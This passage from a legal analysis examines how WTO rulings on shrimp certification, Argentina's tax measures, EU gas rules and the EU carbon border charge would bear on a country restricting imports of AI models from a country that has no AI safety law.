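The statute required a "comparable" programme, but in practice American officials checked only whether a country mandated TEDs in the same circumstances as the United States, and ignored its other measures to protect turtles. The Appellate Body concluded that the United States was demanding "essentially the same" programme from every exporting country. A government may impose a uniform rule on its own citizens, but it may not use an embargo to make other countries adopt that rule without considering whether it suits their conditions.

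The United States also turned away shrimp caught with TEDs if they came from the waters of an uncertified country. The Appellate Body found this hard to reconcile with protecting turtles and suggested that the United States was more concerned with getting other governments to adopt its law. This finding is the most damaging for A, whose condition excludes a scanner from B even if the developer trained and tested it exactly as A's law requires.

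The United States also fell short in its diplomacy. Section 609 required the State Department to seek agreements with other countries. The United States negotiated a convention on sea turtles with countries in the Americas, five of which had signed it. But it proposed talks to the four complaining governments only after the worldwide ban had begun, and even then the two sides did little more than exchange documents. The Appellate Body thought the convention proved an agreement was possible, and it called the failure to negotiate seriously with the others discriminatory and unjustifiable.

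The Caribbean countries had three years to introduce turtle excluder devices (TEDs), but other countries had only four months. India estimated that it had about 47,000 mechanised nets. The United States explained that TEDs had improved in the meantime and were easier to adopt, but governments still needed time to pass laws and set up enforcement. The United States also blamed its courts for the short deadline, but the Appellate Body answered that a country is responsible for what its courts do. The Appellate Body also noted that the United States had made much greater efforts to share TED technology with the Caribbean countries than with the others.

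Finally, the certification procedure was unfair. A country could not formally respond to arguments against it before the decision, and it received no written reasons afterwards. American officials did not notify a country when they refused its application. It had to infer this from its absence from a published list, and it could not appeal. Australia, Pakistan and Tunisia were among those refused in this way. The Appellate Body considered these practices contrary to the spirit, and perhaps the letter, of GATT Article X:3, which requires governments to administer their trade rules reasonably and let traders seek review of customs decisions.

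The Appellate Body found unjustifiable discrimination because of the combined effect of several of these failings. It also found arbitrary discrimination because of the rigid standard and the unfair procedure. It did not say which failing would have been enough on its own, so A could not be sure of winning if it corrected all but one.

### Why the revised ban passed in 2001

Congress left Section 609 unchanged, but the State Department issued new guidelines in July 1999. A country could now qualify without requiring TEDs if it showed that its own programme was equally effective. Officials promised to consider local fishing conditions and other measures to protect turtles, such as guarding nesting beaches. If a country seemed unlikely to qualify, they would explain why, suggest improvements and invite a reply. The department also allowed imports of shrimp caught with TEDs in uncertified countries.

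Malaysia complained that the United States was still imposing its own standards. The WTO Appellate Body disagreed in its 2001 report, finding "an important difference" between requiring essentially the same programme and requiring one "comparable in effectiveness". The second requirement lets the exporting country choose methods that suit it, as long as they are comparably effective.

Malaysia said that its circumstances were unusual. Its boats trawled for fish and caught shrimp only incidentally, and it already banned trawling in the shallow waters where many of its turtles lived. The Appellate Body held that the guidelines were flexible enough to take this into account and did not need a special provision for Malaysia, which had not applied for a certificate.

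Malaysia also argued that the United States should have concluded an agreement before banning imports. Otherwise, it said, any government could offer to negotiate over its own standards, wait for the talks to fail and then impose those standards anyway. The Appellate Body replied that a duty to reach agreement would give every other party to the talks a veto. The United States only had to make a serious effort to negotiate, comparable to the one it had made in the Americas.

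The United States had tried to negotiate. In October 1998 it sent governments around the Indian Ocean and in South-East Asia possible elements of a treaty, and it later took part in conferences in Malaysia and Australia. Talks in 2000 produced a memorandum on protecting turtles, which took effect in September 2001. The panel had suggested that a country as rich as the United States should do more than others, but the Appellate Body thought the duty of good faith was the same for every country. The approval also depended on the United States continuing to seek an agreement.

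Malaysia's objection has some merit. The Appellate Body let other countries choose their method of protection but not the level, so a large importer can still set the level it wants and leave them to meet it or lose its market. However, many environmentalists had feared a much worse outcome, and Chang (2013) describes the 1998 decision as more sensitive to environmental interests than observers had expected.

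A could cite the 2001 ruling in support of a well-run certification scheme. But the scheme that the Appellate Body approved also admitted shrimp from careful producers in uncertified countries. Malaysia pointed out that the US Court of International Trade had again declared this practice illegal. The Appellate Body responded that the State Department was still admitting such shrimp, so it did not have to decide whether the scheme would have been lawful otherwise, though the 1998 report suggests that it would not have been.

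### Do models cross borders as turtles do?

The complaining countries' fleets in the shrimp dispute fished in their own waters or on the high seas, which raises the question of why the United States had any say. The Appellate Body found a "sufficient nexus", or link, between the turtles and the United States. Sea turtles migrate, and all five species covered by the American law are found in American waters, although not every population goes there. The Appellate Body declined to decide whether Article XX contains a territorial limit. It did so again in *EC–Seal Products*, where the EU was responding to its citizens' moral concerns about seal hunts that mostly took place elsewhere.

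For the products it imports, A hardly needs to rely on the reasoning about migratory turtles in US – Shrimp. If a scanner from B misses a tumour in one of A's hospitals, or a customer in A follows bad medical advice from B's chatbot, the harm happens in A. A may ask how the developer trained these models in B, but it does so to protect people in its own territory.

The link is harder to establish when A's aim is to reduce dangers from models that it does not import. A could argue that it has a stronger link to a model on a server in B than the United States had to the turtles. Anyone with access to the model could use it to attack A's power grid, and people could copy downloadable weights to every country. A would also be protecting its own population, whereas the United States was protecting animals that nobody owned.

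But almost any software can be reached from almost anywhere. If that were enough to create a legal interest, every government would have one in every other government's rules on video games, accounting programs and search engines. The link in the shrimp dispute was much more specific, since scientists knew which species were in danger and where they swam. A panel would probably want A to identify a danger that crosses borders, such as cyberattacks or engineered diseases, and to show that the models in question could cause it.

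On that view, A has a sufficient link to B's rules on securing dangerous models, but not to B's rules on the pay of data center workers. Several of the laws that the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would require of other countries are like the pay rules. For example, whether data centers in Brazil create union jobs has very little effect on people in the United States.

### Argentina's list of cooperative countries

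The closest case on services concerns tax havens. In 2013 Argentina divided countries into those that cooperated with it on tax transparency and those that did not. The WTO Appellate Body's *Argentina* (2016) describes eight measures that put the second group at a disadvantage. For example, Argentina taxed certain payments to creditors in non-cooperative countries, such as interest, as if they were pure profit. Companies from those countries also had to meet extra requirements to register a branch in Buenos Aires. Argentina said it was fighting tax evasion and money laundering.

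Panama brought a complaint. Like the developer in B, a bank in Panama could not escape the measures by improving its own conduct, because they depended on what Panama's government did. The trade scholars Delimatsis and Hoekman note that this was the first dispute over financial services to reach the Appellate Body.

In 2015 the WTO panel found that all eight measures breached the most-favoured-nation rule in GATS. Argentina defended six of them as necessary to enforce its tax and company laws. The panel accepted much of this argument but held that the six measures failed under the chapeau.

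The problem was Argentina's list of cooperative countries. It included countries that exchanged tax information with Argentina, but it could also include countries that had only begun negotiating an agreement to do so. Such a country sent Argentina no more information than one that had never started negotiating, and its banks were just as useful to tax evaders, yet Argentina exempted it from the measures. Argentina therefore treated countries differently although they were alike in what mattered for its aim.

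In 2016 the Appellate Body overturned the result on a different ground. The panel had presumed that services from the two groups of countries were "like", when it should have examined whether they competed. As the law firm White & Case explains, the Appellate Body did not then decide whether the services were like. Without a finding of likeness there was no breach for Argentina to justify, and Panama's challenge failed.

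To avoid the same outcome, B should bring evidence that customers treat its developer's chatbot and C's as substitutes, such as price comparisons or records of companies switching from one to the other.

The panel's reasoning on the chapeau is still persuasive, although it did not affect the outcome. A could easily make the same mistake. Suppose D, one of A's allies, has no AI safety law but has promised to pass one, and A gives it a certificate as encouragement. Until the law takes effect, D's developers are no better supervised than B's, and A would find it very hard to explain why D's developers' models are safe enough to import.

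There is some tension here with the shrimp rulings, which encourage importers to negotiate. To resolve this, A should offer talks to every country on similar terms, but should not treat talks as a substitute for safety. If it gives D a temporary certificate, it should offer B one on the same conditions.

### Certifying foreign gas pipelines

Another ruling, *EU–Energy Package*, concerns how A treats its own companies. EU energy law requires national regulators to certify gas pipeline operators. If people from outside the EU control an operator, the regulator must refuse the certificate unless the operator shows that it would not endanger the security of energy supplies. Russia, whose state-owned company Gazprom was a major supplier, challenged this rule.

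In 2018 the WTO panel examined the rule as it appeared in the laws of Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania. It accepted that a secure gas supply was a matter of public order and that the rule was necessary to protect it. But the three countries had no similar procedure for checking in advance whether other operators threatened supplies, so the panel found that they had applied the rule inconsistently with the chapeau. The EU appealed in September 2018, and the Appellate Body lost its members before it could decide the case.

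The EU's position was understandable, because a foreign government may be able to order a company it controls to cut off supplies, and a locally owned operator is less likely to pose that danger. But a locally owned operator can be in debt to a foreign supplier or badly run. If supplies are important enough to justify checking foreign operators, a government should have some way of checking locally owned ones too.

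A panel that followed this reasoning would ask what A requires of its own AI developers. If A refuses B's models because nobody supervised their training, A needs to have supervised the training of comparable models at home. A could still ask foreign developers additional questions about risks particular to them.

### How the United States certifies seafood today

The United States still runs the shrimp scheme. In April 2026, the State Department certified 36 countries and Hong Kong, according to a notice in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2026). Only 12 of the countries, including Mexico, Ecuador and Nigeria, qualified because they had turtle protection programmes comparable to the American one. Another 16, such as Norway and Argentina, fish for shrimp only in cold waters where the risk to turtles is low. The remaining eight countries and Hong Kong use small boats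 and manual nets, or other harmless methods.

Some wild shrimp from six uncertified countries may also enter. Boats in three Australian fisheries and in French Guiana use TEDs, and the State Department is satisfied that the authorities monitor this. It also admits shrimp from certain other fisheries in Australia, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Spain because their fishing methods do not threaten turtles. Farmed shrimp can come from any country. *State Department Makes No Changes to Section 609 Certifications in 2026* (2026), by the Southern Shrimp Alliance, an American industry group, reports that the United States imported 59.6 million pounds of wild shrimp, worth $325.8 million, from 34 countries in the previous year.

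Australia's position shows what changed after 1998. It was one of the countries the United States had refused without explanation, and it still has no national certificate. But its boats can now sell to American customers if they belong to an approved fishery.

A newer scheme protects whales, dolphins and other marine mammals, which also die in fishing nets. Under the Marine Mammal Protection Act, a foreign fishery can sell to the United States only if the exporting country's rules for it are as effective as the American ones. The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), which runs the scheme, decides on each fishery separately, not on each country as a whole. In a decision memo, NMFS (2025) uses the phrase "comparable in effectiveness", the standard that the Appellate Body approved in 2001.

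The agency, also called NOAA Fisheries, assessed about 2,500 fisheries in 135 nations and rejected 240, or just under 10%, according to its *Marine Mammal Protection Act Comparability Finding Determinations for Harvesting Nations*. The rejected fisheries were in 46 nations. The agency rejected every fishery it assessed in 12 of these nations and only some in the other 34, as it announced in August 2025 (NOAA Fisheries, 2025). The import bans took effect on 1 January 2026.

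If the agency had made a single decision for each nation, it would have had to either exclude good fisheries in those 34 nations or admit bad ones. A faces the same choice with B's developers.

Nations can reapply at any time, and courts can intervene. In October 2025 the Court of International Trade suspended the bans on swimming crab from Indonesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Vietnam until the agency had reconsidered them. After reviewing new information, the agency approved the fisheries in Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Vietnam in May 2026, but again rejected the two in the Philippines. By July 2026, after several other nations had successfully reapplied, the agency listed 32 nations with some rejected fisheries and ten with none approved.

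A country can pass one scheme and fail the other because the two address different dangers. Russia has a shrimp certificate because its cold waters hold few turtles, but none of its fisheries passed the marine mammal assessment. An importer of AI could likewise trust B's regulation of medical scanners without trusting its regulation of chatbots.

No WTO panel appears to have ruled on the marine mammal scheme. The scheme follows the 2001 shrimp ruling closely, but its existence does not prove it is lawful.

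### Running the developer in B through the tests

Taken together, these disputes suggest what A would have to do to satisfy the chapeau:

| What A should do | Dispute |
|---|---|
| Ask for comparable results, not a copy of its own law | Shrimp, 1998 and 2001 |
| Take account of different conditions in other countries | Shrimp, 1998 and 2001 |
| Give careful developers in uncertified countries a way to qualify | Shrimp, 1998 |
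| Make comparable efforts to negotiate with all the countries affected | Shrimp, 1998 and 2001 |
| Give countries similar and sufficient time to adapt | Shrimp, 1998 |
| Hear applicants, give reasons and allow appeals | Shrimp, 1998 |
| Certify countries only for reasons that relate to safety | *Argentina–Financial Services*; *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* |
| Check its own developers for the same risks | *EU–Energy Package*; *US–Gambling* |

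A's original condition fails at least the first three points on this list. Unless A has also negotiated with B, given it time to legislate, and set up a fair procedure, a panel would have several reasons to reject A's defence.

Suppose A now rewrites the condition to let B show that it achieves the same level of safety in another way. B has no AI law, but its health ministry inspects every manufacturer of medical scanners, including the data used to train the scanners' models, and makes hospitals report missed tumours. If this catches defective scanners as reliably as A's licensing system does, A should certify B for scanners, even though B's rules are in a health regulation and never mention AI. Even under the 1996 shrimp guidelines, which the Appellate Body found too rigid, a voluntary arrangement between government and industry could sometimes replace a regulation.

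A should also consider whether B has the problem A is worried about. If nobody in B trains models powerful enough to help make a biological weapon, it would be pointless to demand that B set up an agency to license them. A could treat B as the United States treats countries that fish only in cold water. A would have to reconsider if someone in B began to train such a model.

The developer's chatbot is a harder case, because neither B's health ministry nor any other authority inspects chatbots. A may be entitled to refuse B a certificate for them. But A should let the developer prove that this model is safe, for instance by having its training records inspected. If the developer succeeds, A should admit the chatbot while still excluding those from B's less careful developers.

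A must also run the scheme fairly. It should tell B's government what is missing from its application, consider the reply and explain its decision in writing. If A gave C two years to prepare, it should have a good reason for giving B six months. If A is negotiating an AI safety agreement with C, it should make a serious effort to include B, though it does not have to wait for B to sign.

A's condition is now firm-based, with an easier route for developers in certified countries. It has a much better chance of surviving a WTO challenge than a purely country-based condition would, and it would still give B's government a reason to regulate, since B's developers would then avoid the cost of individual inspections.

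Trager and colleagues' scheme does well on some of these points, because an international organisation that sets the standards can offer every country a place in the negotiations and judge them all by the same criteria. But the careful developer in B still cannot qualify on its own. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill does much worse, since it gives other countries no time to adapt and does not provide for hearings, reasons or appeals.

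### When an importer cannot inspect the training

A could reasonably reply that an exemption for careful developers makes sense for shrimp but not for advanced AI, because the danger may come from how a developer trained a model. Training is over by the time the model reaches A, and A cannot inspect it from abroad. A regulator in B can make unannounced visits, compel employees to give evidence and prosecute those who lie, but A's inspectors have none of these powers there.

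Under the chapeau, A would argue that the same conditions do not prevail in B and C. C has a regulator with legal powers over its developers and B does not, so A is not discriminating unjustifiably when it treats them differently. This difference relates to safety, unlike Brazil's reason for exempting its MERCOSUR partners.

The shrimp scheme gives A some support. Nobody can tell from a frozen shrimp whether the boat used a TED, so American officials also depend on what happened where it was caught. Under the Federal Register notice, TED-caught shrimp from an uncertified country can therefore enter only if that country's government has adequate procedures for monitoring the fishery and one of its officials signs a form for the shipment. Shrimp from an unmonitored fishery cannot qualify, even if the boat used a TED.

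A could therefore refuse to rely on the developer's own account of how it trained its model, and could require B's government to help verify that account. For example, B might have to give A's inspectors legal access to the developer's premises, or appoint an official to watch the training and vouch for the records. If B's government refused, A would have a strong case for excluding the model.

This is still much less than requiring B to pass a general AI law. Australia's approved fisheries could sell shrimp to the United States without Australia needing a national certificate. If B's government is willing to supervise one developer properly, A has the information it says it needs about that developer's models. How B treats its other developers does not affect whether these models are safe.

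The reply is strongest for a model that the developer has already trained without independent supervision. Opening the records now may not be enough, since nobody can be sure they are complete. A could reasonably exclude this model and offer to admit the developer's next one if inspectors can watch the training from the beginning. But A's own developers probably have models they trained before A had a regulator. If A lets those models stay on the market after a review of their records, it should offer B's developer the same review.

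## Could a border charge take the place of a ban?

Country A could also admit AI from uncertified countries but charge for importing it. The careful developer in B could then sell in A. A charge would avoid the clearest breach in A's original condition, because the ban on import restrictions in GATT Article XI:1 does not apply to duties, taxes and other charges. The EU already uses a border charge in climate policy. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) makes importers of certain goods pay for the greenhouse gases that foreign factories emitted in making them.

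### How CBAM works

CBAM extends the EU's carbon market, the Emissions Trading System (ETS), to imports. Under the ETS, factories and power stations must surrender one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU limits the number of allowances and companies trade them, so emissions have a market price. This price gives a steelmaker a reason to emit less, but also a reason to move to a country where emissions cost nothing. Economists call such moves carbon leakage. The EU used to limit leakage mainly by giving exposed industries free allowances. As Boute explains in *Accounting for Carbon Pricing in Third Countries* (2024), free allowances weaken the incentive to cut emissions, so the EU is replacing them with a charge on imports.

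The charge covers cement, electricity, fertilisers, iron and steel, aluminium and hydrogen. Importers have had to report emissions since October 2023 and to pay for them since 1 January 2026. They must buy and surrender one certificate for each tonne of emissions embedded in their goods. According to the European Commission's *First CBAM certificate price is now available* (2026), the price in each quarter of 2026 is the average at which the EU auctions its own allowances. EUROMETAL's *European Commission announces Q2 2026 CBAM certificate price* (2026) reports a price of €75.36 for the first quarter and €75.28 for the second. Importers have until 30 September 2027 to surrender their certificates for 2026, and Mondaq's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* puts the penalty at €100 for each tonne they fail to cover.

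An importer can use a factory's actual emissions if an accredited verifier has checked them. Otherwise it must use a default value. The Luxembourg government's *CBAM certificates and price* explains that these values differ by product and country, and include a mark-up to encourage importers to obtain actual figures. If a clean factory cannot find a verifier, the importer may therefore pay a charge based on the emissions of dirtier factories in the same country.

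The importer can also deduct a carbon price that the producer has already paid at home. According to Boute, the price must be a tax, levy, fee or emission allowance that applies to greenhouse gas emissions, an independent person must certify that the producer paid it, and the importer must subtract any rebate. Goods are exempt if they come from a country that belongs to the EU's carbon market or has fully linked its own to it, such as Norway or Switzerland.

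The following example is illustrative and simplified. A mill in Country X emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for every tonne of steel, and pays €10 in carbon tax at home on that steel. Because EU steelmakers still receive some free allowances, importers get a matching reduction. It equals a benchmark, here 1.3 tonnes, multiplied by a factor that starts at 97.5% in 2026 and falls to zero by 2034. With the formula in EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component* and the second-quarter price, the importer owes this much per tonne of steel:

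(2 − 1.3 × 0.975) × €75.28 − €10 = €45.14

Carbon payments on the steel from X total about €55, including the tax paid in X. An EU mill with the same emissions would also pay about €55 for the allowances it did not get free. If a cleaner mill in X emitted 1.5 tonnes and paid the same tax, the importer of its steel would owe €7.50. CBAM thus charges steel from two mills in the same country differently, whereas A's country-based condition treats all of B's developers alike.

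### A tax adjustment or a regulation?

GATT has always allowed governments to adjust taxes at the border. A country that taxes its own whisky may collect the same tax on imported whisky, even if it has promised to charge no tariff. Article II:2(a) permits a charge on imports "equivalent to an internal tax" on the like domestic product, as long as the tax complies with Article III:2, which forbids taxing imports more heavily than like domestic products. If the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) qualifies, it does not count towards the maximum tariffs the EU has promised its trading partners.

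It is debatable whether the EU's carbon market is a tax. An EU steelmaker has to pay for its emissions, and CBAM applies that price to imports. But the government does not set the price, some allowances are free, and a steelmaker may buy the rest from another company instead of from the state. The duty to surrender allowances looks more like a regulation that companies can satisfy by trading.

Even if the EU's carbon charge is a tax, it may be a tax on making steel rather than on the steel itself. The 1970 GATT report on border taxes recorded agreement that governments could adjust sales taxes at the border but not payroll taxes. Governments disagreed about taxes on the energy used in production, which are the closest equivalent to a carbon price. In *US–Superfund* (1987), a GATT panel let the United States tax imported substances according to the taxed chemicals that foreign manufacturers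 had used to make them. The tax was meant to pay for cleaning up pollution, but this did not affect the ruling. The ruling helps the EU, but those chemicals were materials for the product, while carbon dioxide is emitted during production.

The EU could instead call CBAM a domestic regulation that it enforces at the border. Magnaghi's *The CBAM Regulation and US BCA proposals* describes the test that panels use for charges. A charge is internal if the obligation to pay arises from something that happens inside the country, such as a sale, and it is a border charge if the obligation arises from importation. CBAM looks like a border charge on this test because importers owe it when they import, even though they pay later. Magnaghi notes that lawyers still disagree about the classification. If CBAM is a border charge and the carbon market is not a tax, CBAM probably breaches the EU's tariff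 commitments, and the EU will need an exception.

### Does CBAM discriminate?

The deduction for foreign carbon prices is a problem under either classification. Suppose Country Y taxes fuel instead of carbon, and a mill there pays €10 in fuel tax on a tonne of steel. If it emits as much as the first mill in X, its importer owes €55.14, while the first mill's importer owes €45.14. The two mills make the same steel, release the same emissions and pay the same amount to their governments, so the extra €10 is due only to Y's choice to tax fuel instead of carbon. The Belgian levy that a GATT panel rejected in 1952 also varied with the exporting country's laws.

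Boute thinks critics have overstated this problem. If Y requires its mills to install cleaner equipment, their measured emissions fall and so does the charge, even though CBAM gives no explicit credit for the regulation. In the example above, cutting emissions from 2 tonnes to 1.5 saves the importer €37.64, far more than the deduction for the carbon tax. This is a good answer for rules that reduce emissions at the factory, but Boute accepts that it does not help with fuel taxes. Boute argues that the EU could calculate how much such taxes add to the price of carbon, and recommends changing the law to credit them.

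Magnaghi concludes that several features of CBAM, including its exemptions and how it calculates emissions, would breach the non-discrimination duties in GATT Articles I and III. The EU would then rely on the general exceptions, most likely the one for conserving exhaustible natural resources, which the United States used in the shrimp dispute. That exception has no necessity test, and the EU can point to its carbon market to show that it restricts its own industry too.

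The chapeau is a greater risk. Under the standard from the shrimp dispute, the EU should accept foreign policies that are comparable in effectiveness. By limiting the deduction to explicit carbon prices, it comes close to requiring other countries to copy its own policy. Magnaghi also argues that panels should read the chapeau in light of the climate law principle that less should be expected of poorer countries. The EU's best evidence is that any producer can reduce the charge by proving lower emissions. Its defence is weaker where producers in poor countries cannot afford verification and have to accept a default value with a mark-up.

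### Russia's complaint

Russia brought the first WTO dispute over the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) in May 2025 (DS639). According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns*, Russia alleges that CBAM takes too little account of other countries' climate policies, relies on default values and methods chosen by the EU, and in effect discriminates by origin.

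Russia also attacks the free allowances as an illegal export subsidy. The EU decides which industries are at risk of leakage partly by how much they trade, and exports count towards the total. *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO* (Garg, 2026) argues that eligibility therefore depends partly on exports. But an industry can also qualify because it faces heavy competition from imports, so Russia still has to show that exporting is a condition of the benefit.

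The EU refused to hold consultations and blocked Russia's first request for a panel in July 2026. A second request makes a panel automatic, and the WTO established one on 25 September. Business Standard's *India reserves third-party rights in Russia-EU CBAM trade dispute in WTO* (2026) lists 18 governments that have reserved the right to take part as third parties, including India, China, Brazil and the United States. There appears to be no ruling yet and no second WTO dispute over CBAM.

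In the EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), EU diplomats said that CBAM is an even-handed climate policy that complies with WTO rules. They also said that the EU had effectively suspended its WTO obligations to Russia because of the war in Ukraine, to protect its essential security interests. The EU will still defend CBAM before the panel but will not deal directly with Russia, according to EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia's request* (2026). If the panel accepted the security argument, it might say little about CBAM that would help other countries.

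S&P Global reports that India and China have joined Brazil and South Africa in calling carbon border taxes discriminatory. India is particularly concerned about its steel and aluminium exports. It is setting up its own carbon credit scheme, but Shukla and Shandilya (2026), in *Carbon Credits, Not Carbon Prices*, doubt it will count as a carbon price under CBAM. In November, Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) described growing opposition to CBAM around the world. For now, India has chosen to follow Russia's case and present its views there instead of bringing its own.

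### Why AI safety is harder to price

A could copy CBAM by charging B's developer what it would have spent on complying with A's safety rules. This would answer the complaint that A's developers bear costs that their foreign competitors avoid. But Article II:2(a) covers taxes, and the cost of obeying a safety rule is not a tax. If a developer in A spends €5 million on testing, the money goes to engineers and laboratories, so A has no internal tax to adjust. The charge would then be an ordinary border charge on top of A's tariffs. If A has joined the Information Technology Agreement, it has promised to charge no tariff on chips, so any such charge on them would breach GATT.

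AI also has no unit of harm comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, and two tonnes do about twice as much as one. The danger from a model depends on what it can do, what safeguards it has and who is using it. A thousand harmless chatbots are less dangerous than one model that can help make a pathogen. Carbon also has a market price, because companies buy and sell the right to emit it. No such market exists for the right to release a dangerous model, so A would have to invent a figure and defend it.

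A charge also does less good for AI safety than for carbon emissions. The EU can limit total emissions and let companies decide who makes the cuts, but a dangerous chatbot is just as dangerous if B's developer pays A's charge to sell it. If A keeps its ban, B could argue under the necessity test that a charge is a less restrictive alternative. A could reply that a charge would not give its people the protection they want. That reply is convincing for a model that could help cause a pandemic, but less so if A's real complaint is that foreign competitors have lower costs.

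### A levy on training compute

Computation can at least be measured, and governments already use it to decide which models to regulate. If A charged €1 for every 10<sup>16</sup> operations used in training, and the model in B's scanner took 10<sup>22</sup>, the levy would be €1 million. At the same rate, the levy on a chatbot trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be €1 billion.

Making each tonne of steel produces emissions, but making another scanner adds no training emissions, because the developer trains the model once and copies it into every machine. The levy comes to €1,000 per scanner if the developer sells 1,000 in A, but only €10 if it sells 100,000. A would have to predict sales or overcharge the first buyers. It would also have to decide whether to count only the scanners sold in A, since otherwise C could tax the same training again.

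The levy would also share the weaknesses of a compute threshold as a measure of risk, and a developer that used extra computation to make its model refuse dangerous requests would pay more. A could charge its own developers at the same rate, which would give it an internal tax to adjust at the border. But the computation is used up in production, much like energy, and governments disagreed in 1970 about whether taxes on energy used in production could be adjusted. A would also need a default figure for developers that would not disclose their training, which could lead to a dispute, as Russia's objections to the EU's default values show.

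### A safety bond

With a bond, the developer would deposit money or provide a bank guarantee before selling in A. A would return it after, say, five years if the model caused no serious harm, and otherwise use it to compensate the victims. This rewards careful developers without requiring A to estimate the danger of each operation. A bond works best for ordinary harms such as missed tumours. It would help little after a catastrophe that cost more than any developer could deposit, and for models with freely available weights, nobody may be willing to provide one.

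A bond is not a tax, so A could not rely on Article II:2(a). If A required the same bond from its own developers, it could defend the requirement as a domestic safety regulation. Even then, A could not treat imports less favourably, for example by insisting on a guarantee from a local bank that will not lend to foreigners.

A might want bonds only from foreign developers because its courts cannot easily collect money from a company whose assets are all in B. This is a better reason than B's lack of an AI law, but it would justify a bond only where A's courts had this difficulty, and A should accept insurance in place of a bond. The amount of the bond would also matter. In a 2008 dispute over large bonds that the United States required from some shrimp importers, the Appellate Body rejected the American defence because the United States had not shown that the extra debts the bonds secured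 were likely to arise. A would similarly need evidence that the harm it expected was likely.

### A matching domestic fee

A real internal tax has the best legal prospects. A could charge €100 for every scanner with a built-in model sold in its territory, whoever made it, and collect the tax on imports at the border. The money could pay for a laboratory that tests models. Because the tax applies to the scanner itself and A's manufacturers pay the same amount, it fits Article II:2(a) much more easily than CBAM does.

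A flat fee, however, gives nobody a reason to build safer scanners. A might therefore charge €50 for a scanner that has passed an independent audit and €150 for one that has not. If the two kinds of scanner are like products, and B's unaudited scanners pay more than A's audited ones, B has a claim under Article III:2. Even a small excess breaches the article's first sentence, as the Appellate Body held in *Japan–Alcoholic Beverages II* (1996). A could answer that a failed audit reveals a physical difference, or it could rely on the exception for life and health. For either argument to succeed, the audit must be open to B's developer on fair terms.

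A cannot charge €50 for scanners from certified countries and €150 for the rest. Article I:1 applies to charges as well as bans, as the Belgian case showed. A would find the necessity test easier to meet with a fee than with a ban, because the fee would restrict trade less. But it would still have to explain under the chapeau why the careful developer should pay €100 more because of its government's laws. A deduction for safety fees paid abroad would have the same problem as CBAM's deduction, since B might inspect its developers strictly and charge them nothing.

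If A mainly wants foreign developers to pay for their own inspections, a fee is a simpler option. GATT Article II:2(c) allows a government to charge importers for services it provides, up to the cost of the service. If an inspection costs A €40,000, A can therefore charge the developer about €40,000, but not 2% of its total sales. The TBT Agreement also requires testing fees for imports to be fair compared with those for domestic products. Such a fee makes a firm-based condition affordable for A, but it does not equalise the cost of complying with safety rules.

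### Charging for remote access and downloads

All of these charges are easiest to collect on goods. When a customer in A uses a chatbot on a server in B, nothing passes through customs. Until 2026, WTO members had also agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. They adopted this moratorium in 1998 and renewed it regularly. The last renewal, in March 2024, was to run until their next ministerial conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first, according to Digital Watch's *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses*.

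The conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in late March 2026 and failed to agree on another extension of the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) attributes the failure to disagreement over the extension's length. The Nation Thailand reports that Brazil still opposed a four-year extension when talks continued in Geneva. On 8 May, 19 members, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, began applying a pact not to charge such duties. The pact has no stated end date, and other members may join. Some governments have made similar promises in trade agreements, including the WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which several signatories plan to apply among themselves. The WTO-wide moratorium does not appear to have been revived since.

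WTO members never agreed on what the moratorium covered. PwC's *WTO electronic transmissions moratorium expires* counts software downloads and cloud services as covered. The World Trade Institute (2026) notes that some read "electronic transmissions" to include the digital content, while others limit the term to the means of sending it. On the narrow reading, the moratorium never barred a duty on a model's weights. Its lapse does not settle how customs officers would value a free model download or determine where the developer trained the model.

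Now that the moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions has lapsed, A may be free to impose them if it has made no other promise. The lapse gives A only limited new freedom, because the moratorium never covered internal taxes. A could always apply one to foreign and domestic AI services alike, as many countries do with value added tax. Any duties of equal treatment also remain. If a download counts as a good, GATT's most-favoured-nation rule and A's tariff promises still apply.

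The relevant treaty for remote access is GATS, which covers any government measure affecting trade in services. A charge on a foreign subscription affects that trade, whether A calls it a customs duty, a levy or a safety fee. If A charges 10% on subscriptions to chatbots from B and nothing on like chatbots from C, it breaches the most-favoured-nation rule in GATS Article II. If A charges both B and C but exempts its own developers, it breaches national treatment, provided that its schedule promises such treatment for data processing from abroad.

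A fee on every chatbot subscription sold in A, at the same rate for all developers, would avoid both claims. A could require foreign sellers to register and pay it, much as they do for value added tax. It could also offer a lower rate to any developer that passed an inspection, if it offered the inspection in both A and B.

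## When may a government rely on the national security exceptions?

The security exceptions apply only in a few listed circumstances, and a foreign country's lack of a safety law is not one of them. Country A may still be tempted to argue that models from B threaten its national security, rather than that they are unsafe, because the security exceptions have no chapeau and leave much more to the government's own judgement. Under the general exceptions, A has to prove that its condition is necessary and that it satisfies the chapeau.

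### What the exceptions say

GATT Article XXI(b) lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided the action also falls within one of three circumstances. Article XXI(c) adds a separate exception for duties under the United Nations Charter. GATS Article XIV bis follows the same plan, as the texts reprinted by Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, show:

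| Circumstance | Goods (GATT Article XXI) | Services (GATS Article XIV bis) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear materials | "Fissionable materials" and their sources | The same, plus "fusionable" materials |
| Military trade | Arms, ammunition and "implements of war", and other goods traded to supply "a military establishment" | Services supplied to provision "a military establishment" |
| Crisis | Action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations" | The same |
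| UN duties | Charter obligations to maintain international peace and security | The same |

Both treaties also let a government withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. GATS requires governments to inform the Council for Trade in Services as fully as possible when they take or end security measures.

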